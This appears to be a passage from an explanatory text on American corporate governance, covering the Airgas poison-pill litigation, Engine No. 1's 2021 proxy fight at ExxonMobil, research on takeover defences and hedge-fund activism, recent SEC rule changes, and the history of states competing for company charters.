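This left open whether a board that did not want to sell could refuse a fair cash offer for all the shares. William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, where these cases begin, thought it could do so only for a while. In 1988 he ordered the shoe and furniture company Interco to cancel its pill, because the board had already had time to look for something better than a bid of $74 a share. The board preferred its own restructuring, which it valued at $76 a share or more. The restructuring left Interco with so much debt that it filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

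The Supreme Court rejected Allen's approach in *Paramount v. Time*. The publisher Time had agreed to merge with Warner Communications when Paramount offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash, later raised to $200. Time's directors restructured the Warner deal so that their shareholders could not vote on it. The court allowed this because directors may choose the company's time frame and need not abandon a long-term plan for a quick profit. It also accepted that shareholders might sell "in ignorance or a mistaken belief" about the plan's value, a danger lawyers call substantive coercion.

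Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, the law professors who coined that term, had wanted judges to make boards show in detail why their own plans were better. Gilson later complained that the court had adopted the term but ignored its substance.

### Air Products' bid for Airgas

Airgas, which the lawyer Peter McCausland founded in 1982, delivered gases in cylinders to factories, workshops and hospitals across the United States. It had a nine-member staggered board and a poison pill that took effect if a bidder acquired 15 per cent of its shares. Air Products, a larger gas company also based in Pennsylvania, considered buying Airgas in 2007 but found the shares too expensive. Air Products returned after the financial crisis, when the shares were cheaper. In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, the judge William Chandler (2011) set out the six offers that followed.

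| Date | Offer per share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $60 | Air Products shares |
| December 2009 | $62 | Up to half in cash, the rest in shares |
| February 2010 | $60 | Cash |
| July 2010 | $63.50 | Cash |
| September 2010 | $65.50 | Cash |
| December 2010 | $70 | Cash |

Air Products made its first two offers privately and then appealed directly to the shareholders. Its public offer was 38 per cent above the last share price before the announcement and covered every share on equal terms. The Airgas board rejected all six offers as too low. It argued that the company always recovered late from recessions, and that new software and recent investments had yet to pay off.

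At the annual meeting on 15 September 2010, Air Products won all three seats up for election. McCausland lost his, but eight days later the board added a tenth seat and gave it to him. Shareholders also approved a rule that would have brought the next annual meeting forward to January 2011, letting Air Products try for a majority after four months. The Court of Chancery upheld the rule, but in November the Supreme Court struck it down because directors on a staggered board were entitled to terms of about three years.

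The three new directors questioned the managers about their forecasts, and asked for and got independent lawyers and another investment bank. The bank put Airgas's fair value in the mid to high $70s a share or above. In December Air Products made what it called its best and final offer, $70 a share. The three directors surprised Air Products by voting with the rest of the board to reject the offer. One of them, John Clancey, told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill." The board said that Airgas was worth at least $78 a share in a sale.

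Air Products had promised voters that its nominees would be independent, and they were. Directors owe their duty to the company and all of its shareholders, not to whoever nominated them. Chandler remarked that Air Products could have nominated people more sceptical of boards, such as Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who opposes pills. The election therefore let shareholders choose new directors to judge the offer, but shareholders still could not accept it themselves.

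### A judge who disagreed with his own ruling

Chandler ruled for Airgas on 15 February 2011, although he said he personally thought the pill had served its purpose. The pill had given the board more than a year to make its case to shareholders, longer than in any earlier Delaware lawsuit over a pill. Airgas had published four quarters of improving results, and its own directors testified that shareholders had all the information they needed. The pill had also helped raise the public offer by $10 a share, or more than $800 million.

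Under the Delaware Supreme Court's rulings, an inadequate price counted as a threat even when the offer was in cash and for all the shares. Investors who had bought Airgas shares to profit quickly from the bid owned close to half of the company, perhaps more. Air Products would probably have obtained a majority of the shares at $70 each. The board could lawfully treat this as a reason to keep shareholders from deciding whether to accept the offer, as long as it acted in good faith and on reasonable evidence.

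Chandler then had to decide whether the defences made it realistically impossible to win control. Airgas's charter let shareholders dismiss the whole board at a special meeting, but only with 67 per cent of all shares. Its directors and officers held 11 per cent, and holders of another 12 per cent had not voted in September. Air Products owned 2 per cent, so it would have needed another 65 per cent from the remaining 75 per cent, or about 87 per cent of those shares. Neither side's expert could name a contested election in which a challenger had done so well.

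The other route was a second election at the annual meeting due around September 2011. The Supreme Court had recently held that a staggered board combined with a pill delays a bidder but does not shut it out. Chandler noted that he knew of no bidder that had waited and won a second election, but wrote that "trial judges are not free to ignore or rewrite appellate court decisions." Air Products promptly withdrew its offer, according to *Poison Pills in 2011*.

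### The sale to Air Liquide

In November 2015 the French gas company Air Liquide (2015) agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, or $13.4 billion including debt. The sale closed in May 2016.

In *The Long-Term Value of the Poison Pill*, Lipton, Neff and colleagues (2015), whose firm had represented Airgas, called this a vindication of the board and of Delaware law. They calculated that an Airgas share held from February 2011, with dividends reinvested, was worth $156 by November 2015. Air Products' $70, invested instead in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have been worth $121. Measured from the first public offer of $60, the figures were $158 and $133.

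These figures support the directors' judgement that $70 was too low. Airgas shares had reached about $78 by the end of 2011, even without a buyer for the company. But most of the later advantage came from Air Liquide's premium. Air Liquide paid 50.6 per cent more than the average share price over the previous month, which implies an average of about $95. At that price, the patient shareholder would have had about $104, less than the $121 from selling to Air Products and buying the index. At the previous year's highest price, about $119, they would have been slightly ahead.

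Air Liquide may also have paid too much. Smith (2015) reported in *France's Air Liquide is buying Airgas for $13.4 billion* that Air Liquide's shares fell by more than 6 per cent, their biggest drop in seven years. If investors were right, part of the Airgas shareholders' gain was a loss for Air Liquide's shareholders.

In *An Antidote for the Corporate Poison Pill* (2011), Bebchuk objected to who made the decision, so no later price could settle his objection. He called the ruling a setback for investors and wanted shareholders to be able to replace a majority of directors more quickly. A lawyer's reply, *If the Delaware Court of Chancery Got Airgas Right* (2011), defended staggered boards as a legitimate choice that gives a company continuity and a longer outlook.

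One successful refusal is weak evidence about refusals in general. Lipton and colleagues also cite the publisher McGraw-Hill, which rejected a bid in 1979 and far outperformed the market over the next 35 years, but they concede that saying no is not always right. *The Consequences of Saying No to a Hostile Takeover Bid* (2014), a newspaper column about a study by the shareholder adviser ISS, argues that a company whose board rejects a top price will rarely do better alone, because beating the market for long is hard.

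### Do the defences harm shareholders?

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. It distinguished "effective" staggered boards, which a bidder cannot get around by enlarging the board or dismissing directors early. No bidder won control of such a board by election. With such a board, a target's chance of staying independent rose from 34 to 61 per cent. Shareholders of targets that stayed independent did worse than if they had accepted the bid, and targets with these boards that did sell got no premium large enough to make up for that loss. Overall, the boards reduced the returns of targets' shareholders by about 8 to 10 per cent.

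Most of these companies had adopted staggered boards before the courts made the combination with a pill so powerful. Many investors had therefore agreed to a delay in takeovers, which later became something close to a veto for the board. This weakens Goshen and Squire's argument that investors agreed to such arrangements when they bought the shares.

The pill on its own looks less harmful. Randall Heron and Erik Lie examined a large sample of unsolicited bids and found that pills were associated with higher offers but did not change the likelihood of a takeover. This fits the idea that a pill helps a board bargain, as it did at Airgas, where the offer rose to $70 a share, while a staggered board lets the directors refuse altogether.

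Takeover defences may also affect companies that never receive a bid. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick scored about 1,500 American companies by how many of 24 rules restricting shareholders' rights they had. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest rules and sold short those with the most would have earned 8.5 percentage points a year more than expected between 1990 and 1999. The extra return disappeared in the following decade. Investors may have learned to account for these rules when pricing shares, or the companies with the fewest rules may have done better in the 1990s for other reasons, such as the industries they were in.

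Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used differences between state laws to better separate cause from effect. In the late 1980s many states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and each law covered the companies incorporated in that state, wherever they operated. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) could therefore compare factories in the same place and industry whose parent companies came under different laws. After a law passed, the protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

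These managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions, and their employees shared in the benefit. They did not build the empires that Marris and Jensen would have predicted. However, Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that the laws can hardly have mattered, because any board could already adopt a poison pill, which was a stronger defence. If they are right, something else may explain part of the result.

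Companies with staggered boards tend to have lower market values, but this may be because struggling companies are more likely to adopt them. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2016) tried to account for this by tracking companies from 1978 to 2015 as they changed their boards, and found that value rose after a company adopted a staggered board. In the final version, published in 2017, they made a narrower claim, reporting no evidence of harm in general and gains among companies that do a lot of research or depend on long relationships with customers, suppliers and employees. Protection from a takeover may reassure these people that a new owner will not break the company's promises.

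Two rulings on Airgas's January meeting provided another test of whether staggered boards reduce a company's value. The first, in October 2010, weakened staggered boards, and the second, in November, restored their strength. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, found that the share prices of affected companies moved in opposite directions after the two rulings, in a way that suggested investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result was not statistically significant in some reasonable versions of the test, and Cohen and Wang defended it.

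The evidence is strongest for companies that have received a bid. An effective staggered board makes it much easier for them to refuse, and has often cost their shareholders money. For companies that nobody is trying to buy, the average effect may be close to zero, with some gaining and others losing.

### From standing defences to pills on demand

In 2002 most American public companies had staggered boards. Only about one in ten S&P 500 companies still has one. Big investment funds voted against staggered boards, and between 2011 and 2014 a programme that Bebchuk ran at Harvard persuaded about a hundred large companies to give them up. They remain common in smaller companies and in those that have recently gone public.

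Few large companies now keep a pill in force either, but a board can adopt one in a day. The courts still impose limits. In 2021 the Court of Chancery struck down a pill at the pipeline company Williams that was triggered by a 5 per cent stake and aimed at activist funds, which buy small stakes and campaign for other shareholders' votes.

Kahan and Rock already thought in 2002 that the legal battles over the pill had mattered less than expected. One reason is that executives with many stock options can become rich when someone buys their company, so shareholders in effect pay them to give up control. Twitter's board adopted a pill in April 2022, the day after Elon Musk publicly offered $54.20 a share, and agreed to sell to him at that price ten days later.

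## Activist funds and board elections: Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about one in every 4,500 shares of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to replace three of the oil company's twelve directors. Activist funds rely on other owners' votes, as Rockefeller did at Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929.

Most activists are hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, whose managers keep part of the profits. *Governance by Persuasion* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2022) describes how such a fund takes a minority stake and presses the company's managers to change its policies. The fund usually picks a company whose shares look cheap, buys quietly, and then publishes a critique. If the board does not give way, the fund nominates its own candidates for director. Many boards settle before the vote. Funds rarely try to buy control,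 and a board can limit their stakes with a poison pill.

Institutions now hold most of the other votes. An index fund holds shares in every company in a stock index, so it cannot simply sell its stake in a badly run one, as the banks of the 1960s could. It also has little reason to start a campaign, because it competes by charging low fees and its rivals own the same shares. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon call such investors "rationally reticent", meaning they vote on other people's proposals but seldom make their own.

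### Who pays for a campaign

Suppose a fund owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares and spends *C* on a campaign that raises the company's value by *G*. The fund earns *sG* − *C*, and the other shareholders gain (1 − *s*)*G* without paying for the campaign. If a fund owns 6 per cent of a $1 billion company and raises its value by 7 per cent, or $70 million, the fund's share of the gain is $4.2 million. Nickolay Gantchev estimated in 2013 that an American campaign ending in a proxy contest cost $10.7 million on average. At that cost, the fund would lose $6.5 million while the other shareholders gained $65.8 million. Funds therefore prefer to settle early, and removing many bad managers would cost a fund more than it would gain.

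Engine No. 1's stake was far smaller. Its *Proxy Statement* (2021) lists 944,044 of Exxon's 4.23 billion shares, or 0.022 per cent, and a budget of about $30 million. To earn that back from its shares alone, the fund would have needed Exxon's value to rise by about $135 billion, three-quarters of the company's value when the fund announced its stake. Herbst-Bayliss (2021) reported in *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon with just $12.5 million* that the fund spent less than half its budget, which lowers the required gain to $56 billion.

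Exxon's value did rise by more than that in the following months, but oil prices were recovering at the same time. According to Herbst-Bayliss, the fund had made 20 per cent after fees, or roughly $8 million, on its $40 million investment by the end of June. Engine No. 1 had opened only in December 2020, and the contest made it famous, a gain that the formula leaves out. A month after the vote, it launched its own index fund, with the ticker symbol VOTE.

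Exxon planned to spend $35 million more of its shareholders' money than usual on the contest. Engine No. 1 paid its own costs but could ask Exxon to reimburse them if it won.

### The vote at Exxon

Exxon lost more than $22 billion in 2020. On 7 December Engine No. 1 wrote to the board asking for directors with experience in energy, stricter tests for new oil and gas projects, a plan with more investment in clean energy, and a different executive pay scheme. It pointed out that Exxon's shareholders had earned less than those of BP, Chevron, Shell and Total over three, five and ten years, and said this was because Exxon had pursued production at the expense of returns.

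The fund nominated four people. Gregory Goff had run a refining company, Kaisa Hietala had built up the renewable-fuels business of the Finnish refiner Neste, Alexander Karsner was a former US energy official, and Anders Runevad had headed the wind-turbine maker Vestas. By the fund's account, Exxon's lead director replied that they did not meet the board's criteria, which broadly required someone to have been chief executive of a very large company. The fund also complained that Exxon never interviewed them. After talks with another investor, D.E. Shaw, Exxon appointed three new directors of its own choosing.

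Engine No. 1 concentrated on the big institutions. Because of the pandemic, its candidates could spend hours on video calls with investors instead of flying around the world to meet them. It also needed the support of ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, which sell institutions recommendations on how to vote. Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, list whom each of them supported:

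| Investor or adviser | Goff | Hietala | Karsner | Runevad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS (adviser) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glass Lewis (adviser) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| BlackRock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vanguard | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State Street | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CalPERS (California pension fund) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Goff, Hietala and Karsner won seats. Karsner finished 73 million votes ahead of Douglas Oberhelman, the Exxon candidate who came closest to keeping his seat, a margin equal to 1.7 per cent of the company's shares. BlackRock held about 283 million shares, so Karsner would almost certainly have lost without its support. Individual investors, who tend to support managers, owned about 47 per cent of the company.

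Exxon's poor returns gave investors who cared little about the climate a reason to vote with those who cared a lot. ISS thought Engine No. 1's case was essentially about how well Exxon ran its business, and BlackRock wrote about Exxon's long-term finances. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) is therefore only partly right to call this the first board election that was truly about environmental and social questions.

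### What changed afterwards

Some of the board's practices changed along with its membership. Two years later, Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned with the climate, told Sustainable Investor that Exxon had refused for twenty years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions and had never let investors meet the board. He credited the campaign with changing this. In January 2022, Exxon announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050.

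That target leaves out the emissions from customers burning Exxon's oil and gas, which are much larger. NYU Stern's *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) argues that the company's main business went in the opposite direction. Oil prices rose sharply, and in May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, an oil producer in the Permian Basin of Texas. Exxon's output there rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million after the purchase, and the company expected 2 million by 2027. The three new directors went along with the deal, and a spokesman for Engine No. 1 defended it. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects up to 2030 by about a third, to $20 billion.

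A year after the vote, Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, told Inside Climate News in a *Q&A* that a company will fight hard to keep up demand for oil if it has a $30 billion project that needs decades of that demand.

ExxonMobil did better on capital discipline, but Engine No. 1 deserves limited credit because the company had announced deep cuts to its planned spending a week before the fund's first letter.

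As at Airgas, directors nominated by an outsider sided with the rest of the board. Most of Exxon's shareholders seem to have been satisfied once profits recovered. In 2024 CalPERS voted against the whole board, but PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil* shows that every director won at least 87 per cent of the votes, and Goff, Hietala and Karsner each won more than 95 per cent. The contest worked rather well as a way for owners to exert control. It did much less for people who wanted Exxon to produce less oil, many of whom were not shareholders.

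Exxon meanwhile became more aggressive towards small shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their proposal for faster emissions cuts off the ballot. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. The judge dismissed the case in June, after Arjuna promised not to submit such a proposal again.

### Do campaigns make companies worth more?

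Exxon was an unusual target because of its size. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, by Brav, Jiang and colleagues, studies the average effect of activist campaigns, using about a thousand of them from 2001 to 2006. American law made these campaigns easier to find, because anyone who buys more than 5 per cent of a company and wants to influence it must disclose this publicly on a form called Schedule 13D. Investors who only want to hold the shares can file a shorter form, 13G.

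Around the announcement, the targets' shares rose by about 7 per cent more than the market's movements would predict, and they did not fall back during the following year. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases, mostly without confrontation. Afterwards the companies paid out more cash, their operating results improved, and they replaced their chief executives more often.

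In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) tested the common complaint that activists raise the share price by cutting investment, then sell before the damage appears. They studied about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 and followed each company for five years. They found no sign that the early gains came at the expense of later performance, even where the fund had pushed the company to invest less, or that shares did unusually badly after the activists had sold.

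Activists choose poorly performing companies, which often recover anyway. *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value*, a memo by Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the law firm that defended Airgas, points out that employees, customers or the existing managers might have turned these businesses around. The memo promotes a study of the same name by Martijn Cremers, Simone Sepe and two colleagues, who compared targets with similar companies that no activist had approached. They found that the targets lost value, especially those that depended on innovation or on long relationships with employees and customers. Cremers and Sepe had made much the same argument in defence of staggered boards.

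The result depends heavily on which companies count as similar. Defenders of activism have a better test, which looks at funds that owned more than 5 per cent of a company as passive investors and then switched from form 13G to form 13D. These funds had picked the company long before they switched, so the test separates their skill at choosing shares from the effect of their campaigns. Companies improved after these switches too. But a fund may switch because it has learned that a company is about to recover, so the test is not conclusive.

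A more damaging problem for the studies of long-term returns is that most of them give every company equal weight, whatever its size. If a company worth $22 million doubles in value and another worth $22 billion loses 1 per cent, the average return is 49.5 per cent, although shareholders as a whole have lost $198 million. *Long term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions* (deHaan, Larcker and McClure, 2019) found that the good long-term results came from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average. Returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero for the remaining targets, and also for all targets when weighted by size. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what to expect at a company like Exxon.

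Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in 2009 that the high returns were concentrated among targets that another company later bought. On this evidence, activists are better at getting a company sold than at improving how it is run.

Other people can lose when shareholders gain. April Klein and Emanuel Zur found that the targets' existing bonds lost about 4 per cent around the announcement, because lenders expected the company to pay out cash or borrow more. Bondholders' losses cannot be the main source of shareholders' gains, because shareholders in companies with no long-term debt gained too. Workers at the targets' factories produced more per hour, but their wages stagnated. The evidence on research is more favourable to activists. Targets spent less on it but obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

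### One ballot for both sides

In Exxon's 2021 board election, shareholders received a blue proxy card from the company and a white one from Engine No. 1, and only the last card they returned counted. Engine No. 1's card listed its own four candidates, including Goff, and all of Exxon's except Oberhelman and three others. Shareholders could not vote for both Goff and Oberhelman on either card.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, changed this with *Universal Proxy* (2021), a rule for meetings held after August 2022. Each side's card must now list every candidate, and shareholders can choose any combination, but an activist must send materials to the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes.

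Activists at first seemed to do worse after the change, which many people had expected to help them. Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) reported that they were winning a smaller proportion of seats. The law firm Sidley later compared all the contests that reached or came close to a vote at about 3,000 American companies in the five years before the rule and the three years after it. According to *UPC* (2025), a summary of that study, activists won at least one seat in 48 per cent of contests after the rule, up from 39 per cent before it. The share of contests in which they won exactly one seat rose from 10 to 24 per cent, which means the share in which they won two or more fell from 29 to 24 per cent.

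Shareholders who can vote for individual candidates appear to remove the weakest director and keep the rest. There are few contests each year, so chance may explain part of the difference. A single new director can ask awkward questions but cannot outvote the rest of the board. An activist who wants to change a company's strategy may find it harder to win enough seats.

### New limits on shareholders

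The 2026 season was quieter. Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) reports that more activists campaigned over mergers and sales, and that they increasingly used AI to find targets. But more contests went to a vote than in any of the previous four years, and managers won 76 per cent of them, according to Kingsdale Advisors (2026), a Toronto firm that helps boards defend themselves.

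American regulators have made it riskier for big institutions to put pressure on companies. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that an investor with more than 5 per cent of a company's shares could lose the right to use the short form 13G if it threatened to withhold its vote unless the company adopted a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could say. They can still vote for an activist's candidates, as they did at Exxon, but they must be more careful about saying beforehand what would win their support.

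Small shareholders may lose more. Since 1942, SEC Rule 14a-8 has let shareholders who meet modest ownership requirements put proposals on the company's ballot at the company's expense. Most of these proposals are advisory, but some have had large effects. James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, notes that they spread the right to nominate directors on the company's ballot from six companies to about 800.

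In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, its chairman, Atkins (2026), argued that each state should decide which proposals shareholders may make, and that states would compete to write sensible rules. Some states already let companies require a much larger stake from shareholders who want to make a proposal or sue. A related change would let managers use the votes shareholders entrust to them to oppose proposals that are not on the company's ballot, unless a shareholder opted out. The SEC would also end the public notices in which groups that can't afford a full campaign urge other shareholders to vote a certain way.

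In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC counted savings of about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 a proposal, but put no value on the benefits. He cites a study by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, who compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed and found that passing raised the share price by 1.3 per cent. That would be $130 million for a company worth $10 billion. The result applies to proposals about shareholders' rights, not the many about social questions. The comment period ended in November, and the SEC could make a final decision before the 2027 meetings.

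Shareholders were already making fewer proposals, but average support for the proposals rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

Proxy advisers are also under pressure. Companies have long complained that ISS and Glass Lewis have too much influence and make mistakes. In October 2025 Glass Lewis said it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations by 2027, and in December President Trump ordered federal agencies to examine both firms. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business said it would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes and use an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ instead.

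Investors have long been passive owners partly because reading thousands of company filings costs more than any one vote is worth. AI could lower that cost, but investors would still have to decide what the system should look for. If several large investors use similar models, they may make the same mistakes, as clients of the same proxy adviser could.

Exxon has found a simpler way to get votes. In September 2025 the SEC's staff allowed it to invite individual investors to give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting, though they can exclude contested elections. Many individual investors do not vote. If non-voters holding a twentieth of all individuals' shares had given such an instruction in 2021, Oberhelman would have gained votes equal to about 2.3 per cent of the company's shares, enough to keep his seat.

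## States competing for company charters: New Jersey, Delaware and Texas

An American company may incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business. That state's law then governs relations among the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, including who may vote, what duties directors owe and when shareholders can sue. Lawyers call this the internal affairs rule. ExxonMobil's shareholders therefore voted in 2021 under New Jersey law, although the company had run its business from Texas for three decades. Airgas had its head office in Pennsylvania, but Delaware judges decided whether it could keep its poison pill. A company must still obey the employment, pollution and competition laws of the places where it operates, and federal securities law applies wherever it incorporates.

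The states did not have to accept this rule. The US Supreme Court held in 1869 that a state could exclude companies chartered elsewhere or admit them on whatever terms it liked (Lamoreaux, *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, 2023). States used this power to tax outside companies and apply their own competition laws to them, but mostly left voting and directors' duties to the chartering state. California later tried to apply some of its shareholder protections to companies that did most of their business there. One of these gave each class of shareholder a separate vote on mergers, and in 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a Delaware company.

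### Who chooses, and what the state earns

A company's founders choose the state where it first incorporates, usually on a lawyer's advice. Moving later normally requires the board to propose the move and the shareholders to approve it. Shareholders can therefore block a move to a state that protects them less, but they can't initiate one that would give them more protection. If one person holds most of the votes, the other shareholders usually can't block a move either.

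In the year to June 2026, Delaware collected $1.33 billion in franchise tax, which corporations pay each year for being incorporated there. Limited liability companies and partnerships paid another $557 million, and filing fees brought in $186 million. Together these payments made up about 29 per cent of the state's general revenue, or nearly $2,000 for each of its roughly one million residents, based on figures in the Delaware Department of Finance's *Monthly Financial Report* (2026). The largest listed companies each pay $250,000 a year, a very small expense for companies of their size.

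Delaware's legislators therefore have good reason to please the people who choose where a company incorporates, mostly founders, managers and their lawyers.

### Charters with limits

In the early nineteenth century, a company needed its own act of a state legislature to incorporate. Butler (1985) describes how charters changed from an exclusive privilege into something open to everyone by the end of the century. Legislators often gave charters to their political allies. In the early 1840s, eight states and a territory defaulted on their debts, and several states wrote new constitutions that banned these special charters. Companies there had to form under general laws that set the same terms for all.

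Other states passed general incorporation laws but kept granting special charters, so few companies used the general laws. Fewer than a dozen companies used Pennsylvania's 1849 law for manufacturers in its first five years. In 1855 alone, the state's legislature passed 196 acts that created business corporations or amended their charters.

The general laws also limited companies' size, lifespan and powers. Massachusetts and Ohio at first allowed a manufacturer no more than $200,000 of capital. New York let a manufacturer exist for no more than fifty years, and Pennsylvania for no more than twenty. Pennsylvania also barred any shareholder from casting more than a third of the votes. A company could do only what the law expressly allowed or its main business required, and Lamoreaux thinks the most significant restriction was that no general law allowed it to buy shares in another company. A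 merger needed the consent of every shareholder.

Standard Oil's lawyers found a way round this. The company had about 4 per cent of the nation's refining capacity in 1870 and wanted to run the refiners it was taking over as one business. Shareholders of those firms handed their shares to trustees, mostly Standard's own officers, in return for trust certificates. By the early 1880s the trust controlled about 90 per cent of American refiners. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Standard to cut its ties with the trust, but Standard evaded the order.

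### New Jersey's laws of 1888 and 1896

New Jersey offered the trusts a safer alternative. Its company law was already looser than its neighbours', and legislators had noticed that a few outside companies were paying to incorporate there. In 1888 they made mergers easier and let companies own shares in other companies. A full revision in 1896 let a company exist indefinitely, enter any lawful business and own other companies freely. In 1899 Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole group.

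Many others did the same. *Taxing Conditions* (Jerneck 2015) reports that the merger wave at the turn of the twentieth century involved up to half of all American manufacturing firms. These mergers produced many of the companies that Berle and Means later found to be controlled by their managers.

By the early 1900s, taxes and fees from companies, including railroads, paid for most of New Jersey's government. The journalist Lincoln Steffens called New Jersey "a traitor state" in 1905 because its charters helped companies escape the laws of other states. Jerneck examined 28 attempts to change New Jersey's company law between 1830 and 1913. He found that whether an attempt succeeded depended largely on how it would affect tax revenue and established businesses. He describes the politicians as "both spider and fly" because they had built the arrangement and come to depend on it.

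### Woodrow Wilson's Seven Sisters

Woodrow Wilson tried to take back some of this power as governor of New Jersey. In February 1913, two weeks before he became president of the United States, he signed seven acts known as the Seven Sisters. They made it a crime to restrain trade, stopped the creation of most new holding companies and required official approval for mergers.

Companies could go to Delaware instead, which had enacted New Jersey's law almost unchanged in the late 1890s. Tabler's *How Delaware Became a Corporate Tax Haven* draws on a history by the lawyer Samuel Arsht, who wrote that the small group usually credited with drafting Delaware's law of 1899 planned to go into business incorporating companies under it. New Jersey soon began to retreat from the Seven Sisters for fear of losing revenue to Delaware. It had repealed most of their restrictions by 1917, but the companies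 didn't come back.

*Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) restates the traditional account that Wilson's acts drove companies out of New Jersey. According to a review in Jotwell, the law professor Sarath Sanga finds instead that New Jersey was already losing its lead before 1913, because other states had copied its law and competed for the same companies.

If Sanga is right, Wilson's acts did less damage to New Jersey, but they also had less chance of working. Companies that wanted permissive law were already choosing other states, so a strict New Jersey law would have applied only to those that had stayed. On either account, New Jersey could set rules only for companies chartered there, not for large American companies in general.

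### Laxity or good law?

Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic complaint about this competition in 1933, in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about Florida's tax on chain stores. He wrote that states had once limited the size and powers of companies because they feared them, but had dropped the limits after concluding that companies would get charters elsewhere anyway. He described the states' race as one "not of diligence but of laxity" and cited Berle and Means's new book on what had followed.

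The statutes only partly fit this account. Lamoreaux found that by 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey changed its law, just thirteen other states had made mergers easier and six let companies hold one another's shares. Twenty-two still limited how long a company could exist. Of the seven industrial states whose laws she compared, four took three or four decades to write modern general laws, and most of those laws still protected shareholders in some way. Several kept cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all their votes on one candidate. In a company with 1,000 shares and nine board seats, a group with 101 shares can give one candidate 909 votes. The holders of the other 899 shares have 8,091 votes, enough to give nine candidates 899 each, so the small group is sure of a seat.

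But a Pennsylvanian with shares in a New Jersey company did not have Pennsylvania's right to cumulative voting. One or two permissive states were enough to undo this protection for shareholders in the largest companies, even if the other states never competed for charters.

The modern debate began with William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the SEC. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), he accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom", in which its legislature and courts favoured managers over shareholders because the state relied on fees from the companies it chartered. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every large company.

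Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. If Delaware law really let managers take money from shareholders, people would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then pay more to raise capital and lose business to competitors from states with better law. A low share price would also attract a buyer who could dismiss the managers. On this view, managers who want to keep their jobs will choose law that investors like, and states that want charters will have to supply it.

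Winter's argument is strongest for a founder who is about to sell shares. Suppose incorporating in a lax state would cut a company's value by $10 million but bring $2 million to whoever runs it. Buyers who expect this pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the $10 million loss, much as Jensen and Meckling's founder bears the cost of an extravagant office, and therefore chooses a better state. But managers who own 1 per cent of an established company would lose only $100,000 on their shares by moving it to the lax state, and would gain $2 million. Fear of a takeover may stop them, but the chartering state's law also determines how easily a board can refuse a bid, and Delaware's courts have let companies with a staggered board and a poison pill hold off bidders for a long time.

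Roberta Romano gave Winter's side better evidence. In *Law as a Product* (1985), she found that companies usually moved when they were about to do something new, such as sell shares to the public or make a series of acquisitions. She also found that their share prices tended to rise around the move, though investors may have been reacting to the planned acquisitions and not to the law. Romano argued that Delaware's dependence on franchise tax reassures companies, because a state that needs the money has a strong reason to keep its law up to date, while a large state might lose interest.

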